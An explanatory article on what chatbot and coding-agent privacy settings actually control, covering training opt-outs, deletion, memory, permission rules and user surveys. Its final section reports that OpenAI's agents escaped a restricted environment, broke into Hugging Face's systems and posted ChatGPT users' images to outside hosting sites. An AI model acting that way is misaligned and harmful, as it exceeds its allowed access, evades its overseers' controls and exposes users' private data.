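# AI product settings and what they actually control

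## What a setting can control: the path of user data

Settings in chatbots and other AI products let users limit what the provider does with their data or what an AI agent may do on a computer. One setting keeps conversations out of training. Others delete a chat, stop the product from using earlier chats, or make an agent ask before it runs a command. Each setting controls part of what happens to the data, and its name doesn't always make clear which part.

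In a July 2026 test, for example, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent (an AI program that reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer) from Elon Musk's company xAI. cereblab (2026) reported in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* that Grok Build still uploaded the whole code repository, including its history of changes, with the setting "Improve the model" turned off. cereblab neither showed nor claimed that xAI trained on the code. The setting may well have worked as intended, because it governs training, and code can be uploaded without being used for training.

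### The stages

User data can pass through seven stages: sending, storage, human review, training, reuse in later chats, sharing and deletion. Suppose a tenant using a personal ChatGPT account on her phone pastes in a letter from her landlord and asks how to reply.

The letter must first be sent to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs. The tenant can leave information out but can control little else at this stage, because the app's maker decides what is sent with the typed text. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the Gemini apps always collect location data, if only a general area, and a voice recording may begin a few seconds before the assistant activates. Running a program locally does not remove the sending stage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's own machine but still sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, according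 to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

OpenAI then stores the letter, the question and the reply. The tenant sees one copy, in her chat history. There may be others, since OpenAI also stores content on its service providers' systems. Some products also leave a copy on the user's computer. Claude Code, for example, saves plain-text transcripts of its sessions to a folder there. The AI provider mostly controls storage, though a legal duty can force it to keep data it would otherwise erase.

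A person may also read the letter. OpenAI says authorized staff or outside service providers may open user content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. Turning off training removes only the last reason. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of 30 AI assistants and agent platforms and found an opt-out from human review in only six.

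The best-known setting controls whether user data is used for training. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, data sharing is on by default on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, but users can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" and keep their chat history. On a teenager's linked account, a parent may control this setting instead.

Reuse in later chats is separate from training. If the tenant asks for help with a budget next month, ChatGPT may take into account that she could soon have to move. It can draw on saved memory, which holds facts that the product stores separately, or on chat-history recall, which uses the old conversation itself. The tenant can review and correct much of this, but she may not see all of it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary that ChatGPT shows her can omit details that the product can still use.

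The letter can reach other companies too. Some GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) have "actions", which send data to a third party. The recipient's privacy policy then applies, and the recipient may keep the data longer and use it for other purposes, as OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* warns. With agents, the data can pass through more companies. Kochar and colleagues describe a trip in which the user's assistant passes her name and dates to a travel agent program, which passes them to a hotel's program. She typically knows only about her own assistant.

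Finally the tenant deletes the chat. It disappears from her history at once and from OpenAI's systems some time later. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* lists exceptions for chats the company has already de-identified and separated from the account, and for those it must keep for security or legal reasons.

Some stages can happen out of order or be skipped. Sharing can happen before the first reply appears, and many messages never reach a human reviewer.

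### Kinds of gap

A setting affects one or a few of these stages, and often only some of the data there. For example, ChatGPT's training switch does not cover the extra context that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, takes from a developer's working environment, and voice mode has its own control. What happens can differ from what a user expects in six ways. The people in the examples are invented.

A wrong-stage gap occurs when a setting controls one stage and the user thinks it controls another. For example, Ana turns off training and pastes in a client list, mistakenly believing that the list now stays on her laptop. The setting works, and the provider's documents may be accurate.

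An exception is a case in which the provider may act despite the setting. *Ben has opted out of training, but a filter flags his chat about poisons and the provider trains a safety model on it.* Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train models for its Safeguards team on consumer conversations it flags for safety review. OpenAI has a narrower exception for Daybreak, a program that gives people access for sensitive security work. OpenAI may train on those sessions even when the main switch is off. Both companies disclose these exceptions. An undisclosed exception would be a more serious fault, because users could not learn of it even by reading carefully.

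An override is a separate action by the user that cancels the setting for some data. *Chloe has opted out, then presses thumbs down on a bad answer, and the whole conversation becomes available for training.* ChatGPT works this way. When a Gemini user with activity saving turned off submits feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. Kochar and colleagues count such feedback among the carve-outs from privacy settings, alongside legal duties and the prevention of abuse. It seems better to treat overrides separately, since Chloe can avoid one by not pressing the button, but Ben had no such choice.

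Some choices apply only to future data. *Dev opts out in June, and the provider goes on using his chats from May.* OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that after an opt-out "new conversations will not be used", a promise that doesn't cover older ones.

A hidden copy is a copy of user data that the setting does not affect. *Ema deletes the chat in which she mentioned her pregnancy, but the product still suggests baby names because it saved the fact elsewhere.* In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not automatically delete a saved memory that came from it. Google disconnects Gemini chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and once someone has reviewed a chat, deleting it does not remove the reviewed copy.

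The last kind is a malfunction, where the setting does not do what the provider's own documents say it does. *Finn turns training off, the help page says that the choice is permanent, and the next update turns training on again.*

Patient reading is enough to find a wrong-stage gap or a disclosed exception, but finding a malfunction requires a test. Kochar and colleagues say that their audit covers the controls companies document, "not whether they work as described". On the evidence so far, Grok Build resembles Ana's case, not Finn's, because cereblab concluded that the opt-out governs training and that uploading is a separate matter. There was also a disclosure problem, since cereblab did not find the upload described in the installation and quickstart materials.

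### Four settings, seven stages

The table again follows the tenant's letter through a personal ChatGPT account, using OpenAI's descriptions of the settings. "Partly" means the setting changes some uses or copies at that stage.

| Stage | Training opt-out | Delete the chat | Memory off | Temporary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | No | No | No | No |
| Storage | No | Yes, after a delay | No | Partly |
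| Human review | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Training | Yes, for new chats | Partly | No | Yes |
| Reuse in later chats | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing | No | No | No | Partly |
| Deletion | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, automatically |

The first row is "No" in every column, so none of the four settings keeps the letter on the tenant's phone. She can keep it there only by not pasting it.

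Deleting a stored chat prevents its later use in review or training, except for copies that OpenAI has de-identified or must keep. OpenAI does not describe a way to remove the chat from a model that has already trained on it. Turning memory off does not delete chats, but in versions of ChatGPT with a "Reference chat history" switch, turning that switch off schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion. Even then, OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

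A temporary chat (a mode that keeps a conversation out of the visible history) changes the most cells in the table. OpenAI may still keep a copy for safety purposes. The tenant can also choose an unpersonalized version, which uses no plugins and so sends no data to other companies through them. If she saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat and follows the account's ordinary settings.

The columns would differ for other providers. Gemini's nearest equivalent to the training switch, "Keep activity", also controls whether future chats appear in the user's saved activity, and turning it off makes some connected apps unavailable, including Google Workspace. On consumer accounts for Claude Code, the choice about training also substantially changes how long Anthropic stores the data. ChatGPT separates training from chat history, though OpenAI's advice on missing chats still refers to a "Chat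 history & training" toggle. A user who learned the settings under that name could reasonably expect one switch to control both.

### The parallel for agents

Agent permissions are structured similarly, but they apply to actions instead of data. A permission rule is a stored instruction that allows, denies or requires approval for a type of action. Each rule applies only to certain actions, taken through certain tools in certain places.

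A developer who uses Claude Code can write a rule that denies reading a file named .env, where programmers often keep passwords. According to Anthropic, the rule applies to Claude Code's built-in file tools and to the common shell commands that the program recognizes, such as cat, which prints a file. It does not stop a Python script that opens the file itself. The University of Vermont also explains in its guide for staff and students that a control on the file tools does not automatically cover the shell, which is another route to the same files, or vice versa.

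What a rule protects can also depend on which settings file it is in, because a leading slash in a path refers to wherever that file belongs. If the developer puts a rule against reading "/secrets/**" in her personal settings, it protects a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory, and the secrets folder in her project stays readable. Approvals also differ in how long they last. If she tells Claude Code not to ask again about a certain shell command, the permission carries over to later sessions in that repository, but an approval to modify files ends with the session.

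Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program permits. Anthropic points users to a sandbox if they need to block access to a file no matter which program opens it. The sandbox enforces limits through the operating system. A developer who expects the .env rule to do the same makes Ana's mistake of thinking that a working rule covers more than it does.

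### Consumer, business and API accounts

The same label can also mean different things on different accounts. A consumer account belongs to a person who accepts the provider's standard terms. A business account is held under an organization's contract, and the organization's administrators control many of the settings. An API account lets a developer's software send requests to the model.

Training defaults usually differ between consumer and commercial use. OpenAI trains on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but by default does not train on content from business workspaces or the API. Anthropic lets consumers choose whether it may train on their Claude Code sessions. For customers using the same program under commercial terms, Anthropic does not train on sessions unless the customer has chosen to provide data for that purpose.

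A provider that does not train on user data may still store it. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use to watch for abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. Eligible customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store prompts and responses after processing them. This requires OpenAI's approval and does not cover the whole API. The functions for stored conversations and uploaded files still keep their data. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if a scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material in it.

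On a work account, the employer may also have access to a user's chats. Temporary ChatGPT chats stay out of the user's history on both personal accounts and eligible Enterprise workspaces, but an organization with such a workspace can obtain them for a time through OpenAI's Compliance API, an interface for company oversight. Anthropic's equivalent is the incognito chat. According to *Use incognito chats*, an Enterprise customer's retention setting can keep these chats stored for longer than the default. *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* adds that an organization's Primary Owner can request exports of user data that may contain conversations. Choosing "temporary" or "incognito" may therefore not keep a chat from a manager. Employees who want to delete a managed ChatGPT account have to ask the organization.

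Account type also mattered in the Grok Build case, where cereblab had logged in as a consumer. xAI said it never stores code from enterprise teams with zero data retention, The Hacker News reported. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), xAI said retention had been on by default in the early beta for users without that arrangement. Such defaults are often hard to look up. Across the products Kochar and colleagues audited, companies documented the default state for only 40% of settings and actions.

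## What users believe the settings do

Researchers have mostly used surveys and interviews to find out what people think these settings do. The results suggest that some users don't know a setting exists, some misunderstand it, and some understand it but don't believe the company will honor it. These three problems are easy to confuse because any of them can lead to a low survey score for a setting.

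### Nine controls compared

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, compared nine controls they found by reviewing 87 chatbot apps. They recruited 354 US adults who used AI chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant read short descriptions of four controls and rated, on a seven-point scale, how each would change their willingness to use a chatbot to talk about a topic such as anxiety. Participants also rated how protected they would feel and how much help they would expect.

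The table gives odds ratios relative to deleting a conversation. A value of 1 means people rated the control about as highly as deletion, and 0.5 means the odds of a higher rating were half as large.

| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 | 1 |
| Delete account and data | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Anonymous chat (not saved to history) | 0.71 | 0.62 |
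| Use without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Access and sharing controls | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Memory switch | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Multifactor authentication | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Training opt-out | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Local-only processing | 0.25 | 0.35 |

These numbers compare each control with deletion, not with having no control, so they don't show that people would prefer to have no training opt-out. However, the researchers think the opt-out switch made some participants aware of a danger they hadn't considered.

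Local-only processing, in which the AI runs on the user's own device, scored low even though it is the only one of the nine controls that would keep the text from reaching a server. Many participants did not know what it meant. About 157 people saw each control on average, and 33 wrote comments showing confusion about this one. One thought it was a way to continue a conversation on another device, and another thought it made the chatbot faster. Some who understood it expected a less capable chatbot.

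People could give deletion a high score without believing that it erases every copy. Many worried about someone at home, such as a "snoopy spouse", or did not want to come across a record of their own worst days. Removing a chat from the visible history is enough in both cases, even if the company keeps a copy on its servers.

### Not knowing that a setting exists

In 2023, ChatGPT users who wanted to opt out of training had to give up chat history or find a form linked from a help article. Fourteen of the 19 users interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) did not know about ChatGPT's privacy controls. Some who learned of the opt-out switch did not use it because they wanted to keep their history.

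Larger surveys also found low awareness. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, questioned 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly. They had screened these users from a sample of 3,270 people that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 906 users, 53.8% did not know that a company could use their data to improve a model. When asked whether they could opt out, 76.5% were not sure and only 14.1% knew that they could.

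Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 UK residents who used a chatbot at least monthly. Of these, 28.9% already knew about the training opt-out, and 15 people (7.1%) had used it. About half knew they could delete their chat history.

The two surveys' results differ more on training itself. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 75.8% had already considered that a company might train on a user's chats, while only 35.8% of Grosse and Ebert's participants knew that this could happen to their own data. Both teams recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The wording probably explains part of the difference. Malki and colleagues defined model training at the start and then described it as happening to "a user", and people may find a scenario familiar once they have read it.

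Some users would presumably leave the opt-out unused even if they knew where to find it, because training doesn't concern them much. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 73.9% of participants were not at all or only slightly concerned about training, the lowest level of concern for any of the ten scenarios they rated.

Some users may not look for a setting because they think the law already protects them. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental-health support (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). Seven believed that rules such as HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covered their conversations. HIPAA applies to certain healthcare providers and their business associates, and most chatbot companies are neither.

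### Misreading a setting

Malki and colleagues tested what people thought a training opt-out would do. They showed participants a mock settings screen with a switch called "Chat history and training" and asked them to choose among three possible effects of opting out. Just over half (54.0%) correctly answered that the company would stop training on their data but the model would keep what it had already learned from it. Another 36.0% answered that the model would lose what it had learned, and 10% answered that the company would go on training on their data. There was no "don't know" option, and guessing alone would have put a third of the participants on each answer, so some of the 36.0% may have had no firm belief.

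People expected even more of deletion. About 88% thought the company would permanently delete their chat history immediately or within days, although OpenAI's standard retention period for deleted chats was 30 days. About 53% thought deleting their chats would eventually remove what the model had learned from them, and 32% expected this immediately. The question's format may have raised these last two figures, because five of the six possible answers gave a time and only one was "never". The expectation was still mistaken, because according to Malki and colleagues, no company in 2025 was widely using a method that removes particular data from a large trained model.

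Some people are unsure what "training" means. One participant in the nine-control study did not know whether the data "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Another thought the switch let the company use their data without identifying them. Such misunderstandings are probably more common than the study suggests, because Kwesi and colleagues excluded anyone who failed at least two checks on what the controls meant.

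Users are also confused about memory. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users, with ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Some thought a chatbot remembers only the current conversation. Some thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A few described something closer to ChatGPT's saved memory. Others said they did not know how memory worked, and one was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory function at all.

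A person who thinks that a new chat carries nothing over from earlier ones has no reason to look for a memory switch. A person who thinks that memory is a form of training might turn memory off and suppose that the company can no longer train on her chats, which would be a wrong-stage gap. The first belief may have been right for some participants, however, because they used several products and older versions of ChatGPT.

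In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), researchers observed students using a chatbot with privacy controls. One student did not want to disable memory, believing they would then have to repeat the prompt to continue a chat. Another did not expect the chatbot to forget earlier messages in the same conversation. The word "memory" alone does not make clear whether the setting covers the current conversation.

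### Where the misreadings come from

Users probably misunderstand some settings partly because companies name them after a purpose. "Improve the model for everyone" describes why OpenAI wants the data, so users have to work out which stages of data handling the switch doesn't affect. ChatGPT's old combined switch for history and training may have added to the confusion. Kwesi and colleagues report that one interviewee found an option "to disable message retention", but she said she had used it "so it doesn't use my messages to train the model". Either the interviewee or the researchers treated storage and training as the same thing, but it isn't clear which.

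A technical name can be just as unhelpful. Kwesi and colleagues suggest replacing "Local-only processing" with "Your conversations never leave your device", but they did not test whether people understand the new wording better.

Experience with private browsing may also shape what users expect from temporary chats. A private window keeps visited pages out of the browser history on that computer, but the websites still receive the visits, and an employer who runs the network may see them too. Temporary chats have a similar limit. Anthropic calls them "incognito" chats, the same name Google Chrome uses for private windows.

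A user who already overestimates private windows could easily make the same mistake about temporary chats. Five participants in the survey by Malki and colleagues asked for an incognito mode in which the company could not link their data to an email address, which is much more than a clean history. But there is little evidence of a link with browsers, since neither Malki and colleagues nor Kwesi and colleagues tested whether experience with private windows affects what people expect of a chatbot. Some people also want exactly what a temporary chat offers. In the nine-control study, 50 participants said they liked, or would like, anonymous chats because they would not have to revisit their past feelings.

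The word "delete" probably misleads people by suggesting that a chat that vanishes from their list has also been erased everywhere else. Some people also expect the chatbot to carry out the deletion. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who sought sexual and reproductive health information, all participants saw privacy as a strong reason to delete their data, but some assumed they could do so by typing "Delete" as a prompt. The mistake is easy to make because users get other things done in a chat window by typing requests.

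When asked what would make them feel safer, a few participants interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) wanted chatbots that respond with empathy to delete sensitive conversations automatically, for instance after a few months or a year.

### Understanding a setting and doubting it

Other users know what a setting is supposed to do but doubt that it works. Kwesi and colleagues told their participants to assume that each control was available exactly as described, but 121 of the 354 (34.2%) still wrote that they doubted such controls would work as promised, and 59 (16.7%) no longer believed that any control could protect them. One compared this to deleting a Facebook account, saying that you "can't make them delete their copy".

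About a third of the participants (116) said that privacy controls, especially deletion, would let them speak more honestly to a chatbot. Forty of them said this even though they doubted that the controls would protect them.

Better explanations would not necessarily remove such doubts, and some are correct. A user who suspects that OpenAI keeps certain chats after deletion is right, and she may be less confused than someone who trusts the delete button completely. Survey answers don't always show whether a user is confused or distrustful. The 10% in the survey by Malki and colleagues who expected training to continue after an opt-out may have misunderstood the switch, or they may have understood it and expected the company to ignore it.

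Complaints that a choice is an illusion also need careful reading. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort the risks that users described in Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025. Privacy made up 3.85% of those risks. The paper reports that many users saw the data-use settings as "illusory", but gives no count.

One Gemini user complained that turning off training meant losing all chat history, which made the product useless to them. The user did not doubt that the switch worked but objected to losing the history, and the two functions were in fact linked. A company could address this complaint by separating training from history, but proof that the opt-out works would not help this user.

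### What people say and what they do

People who know about a setting don't always use it. In the mental-health interviews, participants often advised others to read privacy policies and adjust their settings, but about half had not changed basic privacy settings themselves. Some had not used settings that they said would have made them more comfortable. Kwesi and colleagues take this as a sign of low awareness, but there may also be other reasons. Five of the 21 participants thought that protecting themselves was pointless, and seven put immediate relief ahead of a distant risk.

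*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a six-month study of US users of chatbots for emotional support. The researchers interviewed 18 people, eight of whom kept diaries for four weeks. Participants who knew more about how companies handle data were not reliably more worried or more careful. Some used temporary chats or products that needed no account, though they had no assurance about what happened to their data. The researchers argue that these people lacked options more than information. That argument is strongest for users who cannot afford or find other support, as many in this study could not, and it may not apply to someone who uses a chatbot to write work emails.

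All of this evidence is self-reported. Participants may give the answer that sounds responsible, and they can advise others without having to follow the advice themselves. They may also misjudge their own behavior. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who asks a chatbot for help with depression may not realize this is sensitive information, and so may report never sharing any. Ratings of imagined controls have a further weakness, because a person in distress at night may choose differently from a paid participant filling in a form.

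A user's report also cannot establish that a setting is broken. Another Gemini user in Li and colleagues' collection wrote that the function for deleting what Gemini had gathered was no longer accessible, and that Gemini "refuses to forget when I ask it to". The researchers call this a broken deletion tool, but Google could equally have moved the menu, or the user could have typed the request into the chat, where it would not delete anything. To find out which happened, someone would have to repeat the steps on a test account and check what information Gemini still retained.

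## Training opt-outs

The effect of a training opt-out depends on when a person opts out and what they click afterwards. Some products also have a second switch that the opt-out doesn't change.

### How a conversation becomes training data

Companies describe this process only in outline. For the tenant's letter in ChatGPT, it would go roughly like this:

1. OpenAI stores the conversation, whether or not she has opted out.
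2. OpenAI selects the conversations it may train on. It leaves out temporary chats, new chats from people who have opted out and, by default, everything from business accounts.
3. OpenAI tries to take out personal details. According to OpenAI's *Consumer privacy*, it works to remove identifiers "wherever possible". Some personal information may remain, according to OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.
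4. Developers turn the conversations into training material. A model can learn to predict the text of a conversation piece by piece, or it can learn from users' ratings which kinds of answer people prefer.
5. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, and OpenAI releases the new model.

The opt-out acts at step 2, so it can't undo a training run that has already finished.

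OpenAI says it trains on conversations because real-world problems make its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, lists four things "improving the model" can mean: training new models, adjusting existing ones to behave better, building safety filters, and ordinary product analysis and debugging. Companies often put all four under one label, and a user who turns off "improvement" may have turned off only some of them.

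If a model trains on the letter, it might later repeat part of it to someone else. Models can do this with books. Christakis cites a February 2026 study in which Cooper and colleagues, at Stanford and Yale, got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 to reproduce 70.3%. But the researchers could start from published text, and a stranger doesn't know how the tenant's letter begins. Her letter also probably appears only once in the training data, while a bestseller may appear many times. Christakis notes that there appear to be few documented cases of mainstream chatbots harmfully repeating identifiable private chats. He thinks the danger is greater for passages that are unusually specific or that a user repeats in several places.

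Asking a chatbot is a poor way to find out what its maker does with your conversations. On February 23, 2026, Christakis asked the five products in his study how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would leak to other users. Each first described the risk as very low, extremely low or negligible, but also said that ideas could reach other people through training. DeepSeek's chatbot advised him to assume that others could read anything he typed. Christakis doesn't treat the answers as evidence of what the companies do, because models can make up facts about the companies that built them.

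### The terms at five companies

Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, compared the policies, help pages and settings screens of five consumer chatbots between February 1 and 23, 2026. He did not test whether the settings worked. The table gives his findings on training.

| Product | Default | How to opt out | What opting out costs | Chats never used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
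| ChatGPT | On for Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or file a request in the privacy portal | Nothing stated; chat history stays | Temporary Chat |
| Gemini | Generally on while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" and send no feedback | Gemini stops saving new chats; outside the European Economic Area and UK, features that rely on saved chats also stop | Temporary chats |
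| Claude | On for Free, Pro and Max since September 2025 | Turn off "Help Improve Claude" | Nothing stated; back-end storage is shorter | Incognito chats |
| Grok | On | Use X's privacy settings for Grok on X, and separate settings on grok.com | No loss of access | Private Chat |
| DeepSeek | Unclear; the policy allows training | The policy mentions an opt-out but gives no clear steps | Not clearly disclosed | None listed |

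Christakis concludes that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default. This claim is slightly stronger than his table supports, because DeepSeek's default is unclear there.

Anthropic says on a help page dated March 16, 2026 that it trains on Claude chats if "you choose to allow us". Christakis describes the same setting as on by default, because users who accepted the new terms in 2025 without changing it had agreed to training. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who clicked through the notice in a hurry may not remember making a choice.

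Christakis left out Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI because they are part of larger products, such as Windows and WhatsApp, whose own data practices also matter. He cites a 2025 policy review by King and colleagues, according to which Microsoft and Meta train on chats by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) also lists Copilot and Meta AI among the products that collect conversations to improve their responses.

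### Past conversations

OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, so it may not protect an earlier chat that the company hasn't trained on yet. Suppose the tenant pasted in her letter in September and opts out in October, before any training run has used it. OpenAI could in principle leave the letter out of later training, but it doesn't say in its terms that it will.

Once a company has separated a chat from the account it came from, it may no longer be able to tell whose chat it was, which makes the chat hard to leave out of training. That obstacle doesn't apply to chats still in the account's history, so for those the limit on opting out looks more like a decision than a technical necessity.

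Anthropic's opt-out likewise applies to new chats. According to Christakis, it may not affect training under way or models that have finished training. He also found that an old Claude conversation can become eligible for training again if a user who has accepted the new terms reopens it. Anthropic treats it as a resumed session, which follows the user's current training setting. For example, a person with training on could make a two-year-old chat about a divorce available for training by asking one more question in it. Anthropic's terms cover the entire related conversation and any content in it.

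Anthropic excludes from its training data the raw content of connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies that content into the conversation.

### Feedback buttons

In ChatGPT, a thumbs up overrides the training opt-out just as a thumbs down does. If someone spends an hour describing an illness, then asks for a soup recipe and gives it a thumbs up, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.

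Christakis found the same rule at xAI, which mentions it only on the help page, not on the screen where users opt out.

Gemini's opt-out also applies only if the user sends no feedback. When a Claude user gives a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, excluding raw content from connectors. Before September 2025, feedback was the only ordinary way a consumer's Claude chats could enter training.

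Companies have a reasonable argument for collecting the conversation along with a rating, since a rating means little without the exchange it refers to, and an answer often makes sense only in light of earlier messages. But that hardly justifies taking the conversation without a clear warning when the user clicks. A short confirmation box would let people decide whether sending the rating is worth sharing the conversation. Christakis recommends that feedback not silently override an opt-out.

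### Conversations flagged for safety

Anthropic's exception for conversations flagged for safety review covers more than training models for its Safeguards team. Christakis quotes another Anthropic help page that allows the company to use flagged chats to "advance our safety research".

Some exception of this kind seems hard to avoid. People who misuse a chatbot have good reason to opt out, and a filter trained only on everyone else's conversations would have few examples of the misuse it is meant to catch.

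The exception also affects people who have done nothing wrong, because filters make mistakes. A novelist asking how a character might poison a rival could trigger one. The risk to her depends on what kind of model Anthropic trains on the chat. A filter that only labels messages as harmful or harmless could hardly repeat her plot to another user, but "safety research" is a broader term and might include models that write text.

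Christakis found that most providers reserve the right to use conversations for security and safety after a user opts out, and that this can include training safety filters. Even a user who has read about such an exception may not find out whether it was applied to her own chat.

### More than one switch

ChatGPT has two ways to opt out of training, and OpenAI's documentation says that either is sufficient. On September 9, 2026, the developer Edoardo Contente wrote that having two made it seem as if OpenAI could train on a person's data even after they had turned off "Improve the model for everyone". Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said that they were two independent ways to make the same choice, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI.

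Sottiaux was right about ChatGPT conversations, but the two routes have not always covered the same products. In the March 2026 version of its help page, OpenAI said that a portal request also covered Sora, its video generator, while the switch in ChatGPT did not. In a later version, OpenAI no longer mentions Sora but warns that neither the portal request nor the switch affects training on "full environments" in Codex, so a developer who has used both still has to check Codex's own settings.

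The main switch covers a few things people might not expect. For example, OpenAI may train on a user's messages to its support service if the switch is on, so turning it off should also keep a billing complaint out of training.

Other companies also split the choice across settings. Google has a separate control for audio, video and screens that people share with Gemini Live, its voice mode, and by default doesn't use those recordings to improve its services. But the written transcript of the same conversation falls under a different setting, "Keep Activity", so it could be used for training even if the recording isn't.

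Grok has separate training settings on X and on grok.com, so users have to know which one they are using. Since January 15, 2026, X's terms of service have given the company a license to use people's prompts and Grok's answers "for any purpose", including training. Christakis thinks this appears to undercut the opt-out. The license allows X to train on the data of users who have opted out but doesn't require it to, so X may well honor the setting anyway.

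### When the training choice changes something else

Gemini users who want to keep their chats have to leave on "Keep Activity", a setting that also lets Google use those chats to improve its models. With it off, Gemini saves a conversation for up to 72 hours, so a person can't easily return next week to a job application she began today. Temporary chats have the same drawback.

Linking chat history and training makes some sense. Google can't train on a chat it hasn't kept, so turning off saving should also turn off training. But a company can save a chat for the user without training on it. OpenAI separated the two in ChatGPT in 2024, and Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* reported that both free and paying users could then opt out of training in the settings and keep their history.

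In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on consumer chats unless users opted out. Existing users had to accept new terms by September 28, and the training switch appeared on the same screen. The setting also determines how long Anthropic can keep users' data in its back-end systems, which is up to five years for those who allow training and 30 days for those who opt out. The five-year period does not apply to conversations that users delete.

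Preparing a new model can take much longer than 30 days, which is a practical reason to keep training data longer, but not a reason to limit users to a choice between 30 days and five years. A user who is glad to help improve Claude but wants her chats gone after six months has to delete them herself.

Gemini users have a reason to allow training, because they lose their history if they refuse. Claude users give up more privacy if they allow training, and lose nothing obvious by refusing. The main problem with Anthropic's arrangement is that users may agree to "Help Improve Claude" without noticing that they have also agreed to longer storage. Google's arrangement is harder to fix with a better explanation, because even users who understand it perfectly can't have history without training.

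### Reports that ChatGPT's switch turned itself back on

On September 9 and 10, 2026, users of the forum Hacker News reported that ChatGPT's training switch had come back on after they turned it off. The person who started the discussion had "made a careful note" of the date. Another user had turned the switch off the week before and found it back on that morning. A third found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Several others, notably in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years.

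An OpenAI employee replied in the discussion that the company takes "a great deal of painstaking care to respect people's privacy", but did not explain the reports. The AI Downside, which collected them, found no evidence that OpenAI was resetting the switch on purpose.

The reports are too weak to establish a malfunction. People misremember settings, and some have more than one account. OpenAI has separate controls for ChatGPT, voice and Codex, so a user could turn off one and later check another. But several people described the same problem, and a setting can easily be lost in an update or a change of plan. A fault that affects only some accounts could explain the conflicting reports.

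A simple way to test whether the switch stays off would be to turn it off on a dozen accounts, record the screen, then update the app on some and change the subscription on others. If the switch came back on, that would show a fault in the setting. It would not show that OpenAI had trained on anything in the meantime, because the company might store a person's choice correctly and display it wrongly.

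If the setting itself did turn back on in May and the user noticed in August, turning it off again would protect her new chats, but those from the three months in between might remain available for training. An opt-out request through the privacy portal might be a useful backup. If the two routes are as independent as Sottiaux says, the request should still apply when the switch in the app changes.

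### The leaked images

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on the internet. The disclosure was part of a wider investigation that began after OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI made that incident public in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models that resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks.

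Adding to this account on September 25, OpenAI said it had found 53 instances in which agents took images that people had put into ChatGPT and posted them to outside image-hosting sites, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. The links were not publicly listed. OpenAI had worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked* noted that OpenAI declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people.

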